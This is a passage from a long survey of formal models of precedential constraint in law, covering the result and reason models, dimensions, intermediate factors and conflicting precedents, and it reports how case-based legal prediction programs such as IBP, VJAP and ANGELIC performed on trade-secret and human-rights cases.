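A tribunal's decision also binds more later cases when the reason it gives is shorter. Suppose the tribunal refuses the third applicant on {d2} alone. It must then also refuse anyone who has a loan to repay and monthly help from a relative, but deposits below the limit, if she has nothing else in her favour. If the tribunal instead gives {d1, d2} as its reason, the decision does not settle that person's case.

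Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, treat the result model as the special case of the reason model in which every court relies on all the factors in the winner's favour. Van Woerkom shows that the reason model can also be reduced to the result model, by deleting from each case the winner's factors that the court did not rely on and applying the result model to what remains. The man's case then becomes {p1} against {d1}, and the applicant with the market stall matches it exactly.

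### Checking decisions against each other

A case base is consistent if none of its decisions contradicts what the others require. Comparing every possible pair of reasons would be slow, but van Woerkom proves that comparing the cases two at a time is enough. In the reason model, two opposite rulings conflict exactly when the stated reason of each was also present in the other. For example, one tribunal might pay a borrower because she has to repay the money, while another refuses a borrower because his deposits exceed the limit. These rulings conflict if both borrowers had loans to repay and deposits over the limit. The result model uses the same test, but with all of the winner's factors in place of the stated reason.

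This makes the complaint about the neighbour precise. The refused applicant can show that the agency is inconsistent with just one other case and the factors in both, without a theory of the whole scheme. She still can't show which of the two decisions was wrong. The definition of a permissible decision also depends on the earlier cases being consistent with each other, so a tribunal with conflicting precedents needs a further test.

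When facts are missing, comparing precedents in pairs can fail to reveal a conflict. Suppose one judge grants bail knowing only that the defendant has community ties, and another refuses it knowing only that the defendant poses a risk. In van Woerkom's version of the model, these rulings don't contradict each other. But if a new defendant has ties and also poses a risk, one precedent requires bail and the other forbids it. Van Woerkom calls this an "inconsistency waiting to happen". It cannot occur when all the facts of every precedent are known, and comparing the cases in pairs then finds every conflict.

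### Adding degrees

Both models described so far use factors, which are either present or absent. Horty later extended the models to dimensions. This is easy for the result model, where a new case is at least as strong as a precedent if it is at least as favourable to the winner on every dimension.

In Van Woerkom's example, a court rates people as high or low risk of reoffending, and risk is assumed to rise with previous convictions, fall with age, and be higher for men than for women. If the court rates a 20-year-old woman with ten convictions as high-risk, it must give the same rating to everyone aged 20 or under with ten or more convictions, including men. Her case doesn't settle that of a 19-year-old man with nine convictions, because his age points to a higher risk than hers but his record points to a lower one.

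With dimensions, the analyst doesn't have to set a threshold in advance, a choice that caused trouble in CATO. For example, nobody has to decide beforehand how many convictions it takes for a record to count against someone. Rulings for each side gradually narrow down where that number lies. The analyst must still decide which side a higher value favors, and a mistake there would affect every comparison.

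Horty reports in *Modifying the reason model* that when he first added dimensions to the reason model, it became equivalent to the result model, so the courts' stated reasons made no difference. The market stall example shows how this can happen. With factors, the absence of p2 is not in itself a reason to refuse anybody. But if earnings are a dimension, each extra rand helps the agency's case a little. The agency can then distinguish the man's case because the new applicant earns at least R200 a month and he did not, even though the tribunal never relied on his lack of earnings. The agency could use any shortfall on any dimension in the same way. Horty proposes a modified definition that keeps the two models distinct.

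### How little the precedents settle

CATO has 13 factors for each side, so each side can have any of 2¹³, or 8,192, sets of factors, and there are about 67 million ways to set one side's factors against the other's. Bench-Capon observes that resolving all these conflicts would take more precedents than anyone has available, and very probably more than courts have ever decided. This is true even though each ruling also settles all the cases that follow from it a fortiori.

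Under the result model, a case with three factors for the winner and two for the loser settles 4,096 of the 67 million possible combinations of factors. If the court relied on only one of the three factors for the winner, the reason model raises this to 16,384. Even if all 148 of CATO's cases were like this and no two settled the same combination, together they would settle less than 4 per cent of the total.

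The figure overstates the practical problem. Many of the combinations cannot occur, since a company cannot both take security measures and take none, and others must be very rare. But ordinary cases can also be open. Liu and colleagues describe a case base of two trade-secret rulings. In one, the plaintiff won because the defendant had deceived it. In the other, the plaintiff lost because it had disclosed the secret to outsiders, although the defendant had bribed one of its employees. A new defendant has also bribed an employee, and the only point in his favour is that someone could have reverse-engineered the product. Neither ruling weighs bribery against reverse-engineering, so the court may decide for either side.

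How many new cases a precedent settles depends heavily on how broad the court's stated reason is. Bench-Capon discusses a domain with three factors on each side and a single precedent, in which all six were present and the plaintiff won. The precedent settles eight of the 64 possible cases if the court relied on all three of the plaintiff's factors, and 32 if it relied on just one.

### Reasons or rules

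Many legal theorists prefer a less strict alternative to Alexander's rule model. On this view, a precedent lays down a rule, but later courts may narrow that rule as long as the old case would still come out the same way. Horty proved in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that a model of precedent based on rules of this kind is equivalent to one based on ranked reasons, although the two appear different.

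The grant cases show why. The man's case would give the rule "pay anyone whose deposit is a loan". To refuse the monthly borrower, a tribunal can add "unless the lender sends money every month". The man did not borrow every month, so he would still win. The tribunal may not add "unless the deposits exceed the limit", because the man would then lose. The priority ordering allows and forbids the same refusals.

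Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin reply that such conditions hardly constrain anyone, because a judge can always reword the rule she wants to satisfy them. They would have courts apply a precedent's rule without exceptions until a court with the power to overrule it does so. The advantage is that people can predict outcomes. A monthly borrower who read the man's case would know that she would get the grant, whereas under the reason model the agency could still look for a difference between the two cases.

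The rule model has more trouble explaining how a lower court can distinguish a higher court's precedent. Mullins notes that on this approach distinguishing can look like covert overruling. The reason model explains it better, because a court that distinguishes a precedent adds priorities to the ordering and keeps all the old ones, so it doesn't overrule the higher court.

Horty (2025) develops this picture at length in *The Logic of Precedent*. Courts decide one case at a time, each with its own view of what matters, and together they gradually build a single ranking of reasons. The book applies the same account to exceptions to general rules and to open-textured words, whose limits nobody has fixed in advance. "Income" in the grant regulations is such a word, and each ruling on a loan, a gift or money held for a friend would rank some of the reasons for and against calling a deposit income.

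### Who decides what the reason was?

All of this assumes that each case comes with a stated reason. Horty's definitions take the reason as given, and Bench-Capon lists how to determine it as an open question. One answer is to look for it in the text of the judgment, although judges often do not label it. Another is to let each later court choose whatever reasons make all the past decisions consistent with one another. This would leave courts a lot of freedom while there are few precedents, and less as precedents accumulate.

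A later court may narrow even a clearly stated reason by adding a fact of the old case that the earlier court had not relied on. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. In his example, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's dog. The dog is a safety or hygiene risk, but it is also an assistance animal, and it is on a leash. The court rules that the airline discriminated, and gives as its reason that the dog is an assistance animal. Later a passenger arrives with an assistance dog that is not on a leash. Under the reason model, she must win. But the second court can say that the first decision also depended on the leash, and rule against her.

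Courts sometimes avoid a precedent by interpreting it more narrowly. Under the English doctrine of common employment, an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by interpreting earlier rulings as applying only to employees who worked together on the same activity.

Mullins agrees that the second airline case can be treated as ordinary distinguishing, with "not on a leash" as a new factor for the airline, but doubts that this approach works in general. The absence of a fact that helps one side does not always help the other. For example, a defendant does not improve his case by having bribed nobody, even though bribing an employee would have hurt it. A court with no evidence about a leash also should not automatically conclude that there was none.

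If courts may reinterpret without limit, a court could go through the case base and expand every stated reason until it included all of the winner's factors. Mullins proves that the reason model would then force the same outcomes as the result model, and the earlier courts' explanations would have no formal effect. Horty responds that reinterpretation is a kind of overruling, which only some courts may do. Mullins agrees in part, because reinterpretation, unlike distinguishing, removes from the ordering some priorities that the earlier court set. But it removes fewer than overruling, which deletes the whole case. Mullins suggests that mostly informal constraints hold courts to an earlier court's wording, and that these depend on how other rulings have since understood the case.

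A court cannot avoid an outcome that the result model requires by reinterpreting the old case, because it must still accept that case's facts and result. An applicant with a loan to repay, no earnings and nothing against her except deposits above the limit can therefore rely on the man's case however the tribunal reinterprets it. The applicant with the market stall is less secure, because her claim depends on the loan having been a sufficient reason by itself. She loses that claim if the tribunal is free to say that the man's lack of earnings also mattered.

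## What decides a case when precedents run out or conflict?

Judges rarely decide at random when precedents leave a case open. In the early 1990s, law professor Donald Berman and computer scientist Carole Hafner argued that HYPO and similar programs omitted much of what guides judges in such cases. A list of factors with an outcome doesn't show the law's purpose, what stage the lawsuit had reached when the court ruled, or how the law has changed since.

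### The fox, the ducks and the pilchards

Berman and Hafner illustrated the point about purpose with old lawsuits over wild animals. One was *Pierson v Post*, a dispute over how close a hunter must come to catching a fox before he owns it. Post was chasing the fox with hounds across an empty beach when Pierson, who could see the hunt, killed the fox and carried it off. A lower court found for Post, but in 1805 the Supreme Court of New York ruled for Pierson.

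The other two cases are English. Keeble made his living by luring ducks to a decoy pond on his land, and Hickeringill frightened them away. Young, a fisherman, had almost closed his net around a shoal of pilchards when a rival slipped through the gap and caught them.

| Case | In the plaintiff's favour | In the defendant's favour | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707) | He was earning his living; he was on his own land | The plaintiff had not caught the animals | Plaintiff |
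| *Pierson v Post* (1805) | Nothing | The plaintiff had not caught the animal | Defendant |
| *Young v Hitchens* (1844) | He was earning his living | The plaintiff had not caught the animals; the defendant was also earning his living | Defendant |

Suppose a court knows *Keeble* and *Pierson* and has to decide *Young*. Under both the result model and the reason model, the court is free to rule either way. It can distinguish *Keeble* because Young's rival was also working for a living, and *Pierson* because Post was hunting for sport.

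The judges in *Pierson* agreed on the facts but relied on different views of what the law should achieve, and the table omits those views. Judge Tompkins, for the majority, wanted the law to be certain. He wrote that giving a hunter a right to an animal merely for chasing it would prove "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation". Judge Livingston, dissenting, wanted to encourage people to hunt foxes because foxes raided farmyards.

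The stage of a case also affects what the decision establishes. On appeal, Pierson argued that Post had no legal claim even if all his allegations were true, so the ruling in Pierson's favour means that a chase alone is not enough to support a claim. If a jury had disbelieved Post's story, Pierson would also have won, but the verdict would have established nothing about chases. Similarly, a court that refuses to dismiss a claim before trial decides only that the plaintiff could win if she proves her allegations, so recording the decision as a win for the plaintiff gives it too much weight.

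The purposes that courts accept can also change. Livingston's wish to encourage fox hunting would carry little weight in England today, where Parliament banned hunting foxes with packs of hounds in 2004. A program that treats all its precedents as equally current cannot account for such changes.

### Ranking purposes

Berman and Hafner's criticism led other researchers to explain the preferences in precedents by the purposes, or values, behind them. Bench-Capon recounts how he and Giovanni Sartor developed this work into a formal method for constructing theories from cases. An analyst links each factor to the purpose it serves, then infers from each ruling that the purposes on the winning side outrank those on the losing side. This ranking can guide later decisions.

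In the animal cases, requiring a hunter to catch his prey promotes certainty. Protecting people who are earning a living promotes productive work, and protecting landowners promotes security of property. Suppose the court reads *Keeble* as ranking productive work above certainty. In *Young*, both men were working, so promoting productive work supports both sides. Certainty supports only the defendant, so he should win, and he did.

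A court can also apply the ranking to facts that no court has considered. If a fisherman has spent a month's earnings on bait, the court does not need a precedent about bait. Protecting his investment encourages productive work, and the court can use what it has already decided about that purpose.

However, the same precedents can support several rankings. Keeble was both earning a living and on his own land. His work alone may have outweighed certainty, his ownership of the land alone may have, or he may have needed both. All three readings fit all three rulings, but they can lead to different outcomes if a tourist in a speedboat scoops up a shoal for fun just before a commercial fisherman closes his net. The fisherman wins if productive work alone outranks certainty. On the other two readings, the court could rank certainty higher and let the tourist keep the fish.

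Bench-Capon and Sartor's method lets each side construct its own theory of the decided cases, and a judge can prefer the theory that explains more of them. That doesn't help when both theories explain the same cases. An argument from purposes can therefore be used in more cases than an a fortiori argument, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It can give a court a good reason to decide for one side without showing that the precedents require that decision.

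A simple ranking of purposes is also too crude when they are at stake to different degrees. US police may search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause and the delay might lose evidence or endanger the public. Bench-Capon describes the precedents as points on a chart with urgency on one axis and privacy on the other. Over much of the chart, a little more urgency can justify a little more intrusion. But if both were extreme, as in an intimate body search to stop an immediate threat to someone's life, the court would have to choose between them.

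In *Legal case-based reasoning as practical reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat a ruling as an action that a judge must justify. They reconstruct the opinions in *Pierson* using software agents with different beliefs, goals and values. One agent argues that, in the circumstances, deciding for one side would achieve a goal that promotes a value. Another can dispute the circumstances, deny that the decision would promote the value, propose a different way to promote it, or point to a harmful side effect.

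The grant applicant could use these objections. If the agency said that it refused people with unexplained deposits to prevent fraud, she could reply that a letter from her cousin would prevent fraud equally well. To support such an exchange, a system would have to record each factor's purpose. Judges don't always name a purpose as plainly as Tompkins did, so an analyst would often have to supply it, and the applicant might disagree with the analyst.

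### One issue at a time

Some cases seem unsettled only because a model weighs facts against each other that bear on different questions. The previous section described a trade-secret dispute in which the defendant had bribed an employee, but someone could have reverse-engineered the product. There was no precedent for weighing one fact against the other. Perhaps none is needed, because the bribery concerns how the defendant got the information, while how easily the product could be reverse-engineered concerns whether the information was valuable enough to protect.

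To win, a trade-secret plaintiff has to succeed on value, on secrecy, and on either improper means or breach of confidence. In *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, Bench-Capon (2021) groups the factors under these issues and looks for a precedent on each issue. In an invented case he discusses, *Bribed*, the plaintiff took security measures but also told outsiders about the secret, the product could be reverse-engineered, and the defendant bribed an employee.

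| Issue in *Bribed* | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Relevant precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the plaintiff keep the information secret? | Security measures (F6) | Disclosures to outsiders (F10) | *Deceived*: security measures prevailed |
| Was the information valuable? | Security measures (F6) | Product could be reverse-engineered (F16) | *Mason*: security measures prevailed |
| Did the defendant use improper means? | Bribery (F2) | Nothing | None needed |

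*Deceived* is also invented, but *Mason* is a real 1987 dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Neither precedent as a whole requires a ruling for the plaintiff in *Bribed*, because each includes a fact that *Bribed* lacks. The defendant in *Deceived* used deception, and the defendant in *Mason* knew the information was confidential. But these facts bear on how the defendant got the information, which is not in dispute in *Bribed*. If a court may use part of each precedent, the plaintiff wins on every issue.

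Grouping by issue also rules out a bad counterexample. In another invented precedent, *NoMeasures*, the defendant had bribed an employee, the plaintiff had told outsiders, and the plaintiff lost. *NoMeasures* and *Deceived* each share two factors with *Bribed*, so a program that only counts shared factors would treat them as equally close to it. But the plaintiff in *NoMeasures* had taken no security measures, so the case doesn't show what happens when a plaintiff has taken them.

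The plaintiff's victory in *Bribed* depends on choices the analyst made. The product in *Mason* was unique, which also helped the plaintiff there, so under the result model the defendant can distinguish the case. Bench-Capon responds by using the reason model, since the judgment's passage on reverse-engineering does not rely on uniqueness. He also lists security measures under both secrecy and value, reasoning that information worth guarding is probably valuable. If he had listed them only under secrecy, nothing would have supported the plaintiff on value, and she would have lost.

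A system that works this way has to record which issues each factor bears on and how the court decided each issue. The final outcome is not enough, because a plaintiff can win on secrecy but lose her case, and a later plaintiff could still rely on the finding about secrecy.

### Should each step bind?

Courts often reach a decision on one issue through several smaller conclusions. CATO's hierarchy of intermediate factors represents these steps, but the original result and reason models go straight from the basic factors to the outcome. In his thesis, van Woerkom extends the result model so that precedents can bind at every step.

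In one of his examples, a court has found that a defendant over 21 with previous convictions posed a risk of reoffending. Another court refused bail because of such a risk, even though the defendant was likely to appear for trial. A judge must now decide whether to grant bail to a man over 21 who has previous convictions and is likely to appear. The first ruling requires her to find that he poses a risk, and the second then requires her to refuse bail. Neither precedent alone would require her to refuse it. The first court's finding about risk would bind her even if that court had granted bail for other reasons.

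Bench-Capon objects to this way of combining precedents. Most of the debate has been about an invented family with two children, Max and Emma. Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and his mother, Jo, let him have ice cream. Emma then asks her father, Jack, for ice cream. She made her bed but interrupted her teacher.

Emma can argue that folding clothes and making a bed are both ways to tidy a room, and therefore good behaviour at home. Inattention and interrupting are both bad behaviour at school. Jo already decided in Max's case that good behaviour at home matters more than bad behaviour at school, so Jack must let Emma have ice cream too. But if only the basic factors bind, Max's case doesn't help Emma, because she and Max share none of them.

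Bench-Capon argues in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* that intermediate factors should explain decisions but not bind anyone. For example, Jack might reasonably think that interrupting a teacher is worse than being inattentive because it disrupts the lesson for everybody. The general label "bad behaviour at school" hides this difference. The parents could test whether behaviour at home always outranks behaviour at school by ruling on every combination, but the basic factors would then settle all those cases on their own.

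Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, take the opposite view. They had developed a hierarchical version of the reason model, and they argue that without intermediate factors, people can no longer describe decisions in general terms or justify them by saying which general considerations matter more. For example, Jo could no longer tell Max that he may have ice cream because behaving well at home matters more than behaving badly at school.

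Reasoning in steps can also bind a decision-maker less tightly. Suppose that on another day Emma folds her clothes, interrupts her teacher and hands in her homework, and Jack gives her ice cream. Max then folds his clothes and interrupts his teacher but hands in no homework. Canavotto and Horty translate Emma's case into basic factors by counting only the folded clothes as a reason for ice cream, since parents expect homework and don't reward it. Folding clothes then outranks interrupting, so Max must get ice cream. If the parents reason in steps, they can refuse him. Emma's homework made up for her interruption, so Jack never weighed good behaviour at home against bad behaviour at school when he decided her case.

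Bench-Capon would correct the translation by adding the homework to the reason for Emma's ice cream. Canavotto and Horty prefer to call the homework an enabler, something that allows a reason to count without being a reason itself. On either view, a record that lists only the folded clothes would mislead the next decision-maker.

In *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) reply to Bench-Capon's original objection about Emma and her bed. They point out that van Woerkom's model gives her ice cream only if someone has already found that she tidied her room. Otherwise, she has to derive that finding from Max's case, and Max tidied his room by folding his clothes, which she did not do.

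Intermediate concepts can also vary by degree, which makes them dimensions. Suppose Max's behaviour scores 2 at home and 3 at school, where a higher score is better. Emma scores 3 at home, because making a bed does more to tidy a room than folding clothes. Max's case requires Jack to give her ice cream if she did at least as well as Max in both places. She did better at home, but she interrupted her teacher and Max did not. His case therefore doesn't guarantee her a 3 at school, and Jack may refuse. If she had only been inattentive, as Max was, Jack would have to agree. The numbers only rank behaviour, and any other ordering would work in the same way.

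This answers the objection about differing strengths, but somebody still has to decide that making a bed counts for more than folding clothes, and Emma and Max might well disagree. Prakken and van Woerkom fairly point out that basic factors have the same problem. How strongly the bribery factor applies may depend on exactly what the defendant did, yet a model with only basic factors treats all bribes alike. So Bench-Capon's objection also counts against the approach he prefers.

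They argue only that their model suits a legal system in which intermediate concepts affect the outcome, and that a decision-maker who uses such concepts to explain decisions should at least use them consistently. They don't claim to know whether common-law courts reason in steps. They also note that nobody had yet built a version of the hierarchical reason model with degrees.

A system that applies precedents step by step would need each court's findings on the intermediate concepts, and sometimes how strongly each concept applied. It would also have to distinguish a case where the court found that a defendant posed no risk from one where it made no finding about risk. In the grant dispute, a tribunal might have found that a man whose sister lent him money every month had "regular support". If such intermediate findings are binding, the agency could use this one against an applicant with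 similar loans, even if the man won his appeal on other grounds.

### When precedents contradict each other

Precedents can also conflict. The standard models assume a consistent case base, but real courts sometimes contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example with three trade-secret cases, here called *Ash*, *Birch* and *Cedar*.

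| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ash* | Security measures | Product could be reverse-engineered; plaintiff disclosed the secret | Plaintiff |
| *Birch* | Security measures; deception by the defendant | Product could be reverse-engineered | Defendant |
| *Cedar* | Security measures; deception by the defendant | Product could be reverse-engineered; plaintiff disclosed the secret | To be decided |

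The plaintiff in *Cedar* has everything that helped the plaintiff in *Ash*, plus evidence of deception, and nothing new counts against her, so under the result model she must win. But the defendant in *Cedar* has everything that helped the defendant in *Birch*, plus the plaintiff's disclosure, and nothing new counts against him, so he must win too. *Ash* and *Birch* also contradict each other directly, because the plaintiff in *Birch* had a stronger case than the plaintiff in *Ash* but lost.

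Canavotto's *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* develops a suggestion by Horty for generalising the reason model to precedents that conflict. Under this approach, a court that inherits contradictions should not add new ones. Suppose the court in *Ash* relied on the security measures and the court in *Birch* relied on the possibility of reverse-engineering. The court in *Cedar* could repeat either reason without introducing a new ranking. It would therefore be free to choose between them, but it would still be bound by precedents on other matters.

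Lawyers would first ask which courts decided *Ash* and *Birch*, and when. Di Florio and colleagues add this information. In their model, a precedent can bind only if it is earlier than the new case and comes from a court that the deciding court has to follow. It stops binding once a court with the power to overrule it does so. If the remaining precedents still conflict, the deciding court follows the most recent one from the highest court.

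A precedent can also lose its force if the court that made it ignored a ruling it had to follow. Lawyers call such a decision *per incuriam*, Latin for "through lack of care". A court may disregard its own decisions of this kind, but not those of a higher court. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, insisted on this limit in *Cassell v Broome*.

Di Florio and colleagues base their example of a court system on England and Wales. Decisions of the Court of Appeal bind that court and the High Court below it. The High Court follows its own decisions, which is a simplification, and decisions of the county courts bind nobody. If *Cedar* comes before the High Court, the rules give these results:

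| *Ash* (plaintiff won) | *Birch* (defendant won) | Effect | Winner of *Cedar* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal, 2010 | High Court, 2015 | *Birch* ignored a binding precedent, so the High Court may disregard it | Plaintiff |
| High Court, 2010 | Court of Appeal, 2015 | *Birch* overruled *Ash* | Defendant |
| Court of Appeal, 2010 | Court of Appeal, 2015 | *Birch* ignored a binding precedent but still binds the High Court; it is also more recent | Defendant |
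| Court of Appeal, May 2015 | Court of Appeal, the same week | Neither court could have taken account of the other ruling | Unresolved |

In the third row, the High Court must follow *Birch*, although the Court of Appeal should not have decided it that way. If the plaintiff appeals, the Court of Appeal may disregard its mistake in *Birch* and follow *Ash*. She should therefore lose in the High Court and win on appeal, even though the facts and precedents are the same.

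Working out whether a court ignored a binding precedent can require a long search. Suppose *Birch* contradicts *Ash*, but a higher court overruled *Ash* before the *Birch* ruling. Then the court in *Birch* did nothing wrong. But if the higher court itself ignored a decision it had to follow, it did not validly overrule *Ash*. The model resolves such questions by tracing the connected precedents until it reaches cases with no relevant history.

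Courts don't always fit these categories. The UK Supreme Court normally treats its past decisions as binding but can depart from them, and it usually sits with more judges when it does. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo's *When Precedents Clash* (2024) therefore marks each case in which a court had the power to overrule itself. In their 2025 model, they make the simpler assumption that the Supreme Court is never bound by its own decisions.

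Di Florio and colleagues also differ from Gabriel Broughton, who had already added court levels to a formal model in 2019. In his model, if any past decision violated a higher court's precedent, the precedents can no longer force the outcome of a new case. Di Florio and colleagues let a court discard its own offending decisions and apply the rest. This seems closer to what a working court would need, since one careless judgment would otherwise release later courts from every precedent.

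The court's level and the date normally appear on the judgment, so they are much easier to record than purposes or degrees of behaviour. A system also needs a list of which courts bind which others and who can overrule whom. But if a higher court reaches the opposite result in a relevant case, the model treats this as overruling the earlier case, even if the judges meant only to distinguish it. The paper states that if a precedent is relevant "it cannot be distinguished".

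These rules offer the grant applicant little help unless a tribunal has ruled on a case like hers. In the model, her neighbour's approval is like a county court judgment, which binds nobody. She would have a much stronger claim on the same facts if an appeal tribunal whose decisions bind the agency had ordered it to pay the neighbour.

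## How well did the programs predict real rulings?

Precedents leave many cases open, but courts still have to decide them. Researchers test whether a program has captured how courts do this by running it on the facts of a decided case, with the outcome hidden, and comparing its answer with the ruling. HYPO and CATO were not designed for this, since they generate arguments for both sides. Ashley and another of his students, Stefanie Brüninghaus, used CATO's factors in Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a program that predicts which side will win.

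### Predicting one issue at a time

IBP starts from a logical model of a trade-secret claim, which its developers took from the *Restatement of Torts*. The plaintiff wins if

the information was valuable AND she tried to keep it secret AND (the defendant used improper means OR (there was a confidential relationship AND the defendant used the information)).

IBP sorts the factors in a new case under these five issues. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, the program predicts that side will win it. If they conflict, it retrieves every precedent that contains all of them and tests the hypothesis that the side that won most of these precedents will win again. Any precedent that went the other way is a counterexample, and the program abstains on the issue unless it can explain the counterexample away. If no precedent contains all the factors, it drops some of them and searches again.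 Finally, it uses the logical model to combine its answers on the issues.

*Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) reprints IBP's output for *Dynamics*, a 1980 Massachusetts case. The plaintiff made a unique product, took security measures and had a nondisclosure agreement with the defendant. But the agreement did not specify what was confidential, and the plaintiff had disclosed its information in a public forum. IBP did not count the agreement's vagueness under any issue.

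| Issue in *Dynamics* | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Precedents with the same factors | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential relationship | Nondisclosure agreement (F4) | Nothing | None needed | Plaintiff |
| Efforts to keep the secret | Nondisclosure agreement (F4); security measures (F6) | Public disclosure (F27) | Four, all won by the defendant | Defendant |
| Value of the information | Unique product (F15) | Public disclosure (F27) | One, won by the defendant | Defendant |

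The plaintiff needed to win on both secrecy and value, so IBP predicted a ruling for the defendant, which was correct.

The precedent on value, *National Rejectors*, is weaker evidence than it looks because the plaintiff had also taken no security measures, which alone could have lost it the case, however valuable its information was. IBP selects precedents by issue, but its only record of each result is who won overall, so it can treat a loss on secrecy as a loss on value.

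The developers partly dealt with this problem by marking some factors as "knockout" factors. Bench-Capon reports that they required such a factor to describe conduct that trade-secret law typically forbids or encourages, and to raise a side's chance of winning by at least 80 per cent over the baseline. One example is the plaintiff's waiver of confidentiality. If most plaintiffs with a certain set of secrecy factors won, but one who had waived confidentiality lost, the waiver probably explains the loss. IBP can therefore set that case aside when it predicts who will win on secrecy.

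IBP's main test used CATO's 148 cases and about 36 more. The program predicted the outcome of each case using all the others as precedents. Bench-Capon tabulates the results for IBP, HYPO and naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that combines the effect each factor has had on plaintiffs' chances in other cases.

| Program | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when it answered |
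|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3% | 93.4% |

Published counts of the cases differ slightly. The rows of this table add up to 186, but Bench-Capon gives 184 in his text, and Grabmair gives 186 in one paragraph and 185 in the next. IBP's accuracy is between 91 and 92 per cent on any of these counts.

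HYPO was the most accurate of the three when it gave an answer, but it abstained on more than a quarter of the cases. Deciding those by coin toss would have raised its accuracy on all cases to about 82 per cent. Abstaining is a drawback in a prediction contest, but a litigant might be glad to learn that the precedents do not clearly favour either side. In *Computer Models for Legal Prediction*, Ashley and Bruninghaus (2006) also wanted a program to do more than predict accurately, and IBP shows its user the counterexamples and gives reasons why they do not apply. Ashley and Bruninghaus thought that such predictions could be useful in analysing a new case, but that it would be risky to rely on them for purposes such as estimating a settlement.

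### How much of the score comes from the reasoning?

Grabmair rebuilt IBP from its published descriptions, but his version reached only 85.4 per cent accuracy on the 185 cases, not the original 91 per cent. He could not be sure which factors the original had placed under which issues, and that placement affects accuracy. When he used his own version of the legal model, which moves a few factors and always requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant used the information, accuracy fell to 79 per cent. Both models are reasonable readings of the same passage in the *Restatement*.

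About a third of the cases were also very easy, because all the factors in each favoured the same side. Grabmair removed these cases and compared several methods on the remaining 121. One was his own program, VJAP, which builds arguments about how the facts affect purposes such as fair competition and learns from past cases how much weight to give each effect.

| Method | Accuracy on 121 cases with factors on both sides |
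|---|---|
| IBP without the ability to explain away counterexamples | 58.7% |
| Always predicting that the plaintiff wins | 61.2% |
| IBP | 81.0% |
| VJAP, citing only earlier cases | 84.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.3% |

IBP relied so heavily on its knockout factors that, without them, it did slightly worse than a program that always chose the plaintiff. People had marked these factors by hand, so IBP had what Grabmair calls "the benefit of knowing the impact of certain factors beforehand".

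Naive Bayes did as well as VJAP and better than IBP, even though it does not compare precedents, separate issues or construct arguments. It beat IBP by only four cases, and Grabmair did not test for statistical significance because the collection was small and its compilers had chosen cases to cover a good range of issues and factors. But if a method that just combines the effects of factors can do this well, a high score is not evidence that a program reasons as lawyers do. Most of the information needed to predict the outcome must already be in the lists of factors.

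People with legal expertise compiled those lists during the HYPO, CATO and IBP projects by reading the courts' written decisions. A decision normally states who won and why, so these readers almost certainly knew the outcome. In *USM v Marson*, the choice between "security measures" and "no security measures" nearly settled the case, and someone who has just read that USM won is likely to choose "security measures". This can happen even to a careful reader, because a judge who rules for the plaintiff will naturally emphasize the precautions the plaintiff took.

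If a case has no factors about whether the defendant used the information, VJAP assumes that he conceded the point, because the judge would otherwise have discussed it. This is a sensible way to read a judgment, but a lawyer advising a client before trial does not yet know what the other side will concede. The lawyer also cannot cite future rulings, which IBP could do in its test. Restricting VJAP to citing cases decided at least a year earlier did not lower its accuracy, which was 79.3 per cent when it could cite cases from any year. However, both versions learned their weights from later cases as well as earlier ones.

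### Models built by hand

Researchers at the University of Liverpool later developed ANGELIC, a method for turning a body of case law into a program. The designer arranges the issues, intermediate factors and basic factors in a tree, and writes conditions for accepting each one. The designer uses precedents to write these conditions, but the finished program does not have to search them when a new case arrives. A user can trace the program's answer down the tree to the facts.

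Bench-Capon reports tests of several ANGELIC programs on 32 trade-secret cases. A version based on CATO got 25 right, or 78 per cent. Another got 29 right, and two refined versions each got 31, or about 97 per cent. That top score looks better than IBP's 91 per cent, but with only 32 cases, each case is worth about three percentage points. The researchers could not use the full collection because most of IBP's case analyses were never released. A designer can also revise a program's conditions after seeing which cases it gets wrong. Its score on the same cases then measures how well it fits known rulings, and fitting those is easier than predicting unknown ones.

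The Liverpool group also applied the method to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes in European Court of Human Rights*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2020) compared such a model with machine learning on how accurately each reproduced the court's decisions and how well each explained them. In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, the same three researchers describe how they developed a model of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, into practical tools and evaluated it.

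Someone still has to supply such a model with the facts of each case. *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, reports two studies in which trained annotators labelled the court's cases according to an ANGELIC model. The researchers use the labels to train and test machine-learning systems meant to predict outcomes and explain them in the model's legal terms.

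### When a program has to read the case

Brüninghaus and Ashley had tried to automate this step with a program called SMILE, which looked for CATO's factors in short summaries of trade-secret cases. SMILE identified the factors more accurately after its developers replaced the names of companies and people with their roles, such as "plaintiff", so that wording from different disputes could match. IBP then predicted the outcome from the factors SMILE had found. According to Bench-Capon, the accuracy of the two programs together was much closer to 70 per cent than to IBP's usual 91 per cent.

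Most of the difficulty was therefore in reading the summaries. "The company kept its drawings in a locked room" and "visitors had to sign in at the gate" share few words, but both may indicate security measures. SMILE's task was somewhat easier because the summaries used the language of the court's decision, although they left out phrases about who won.

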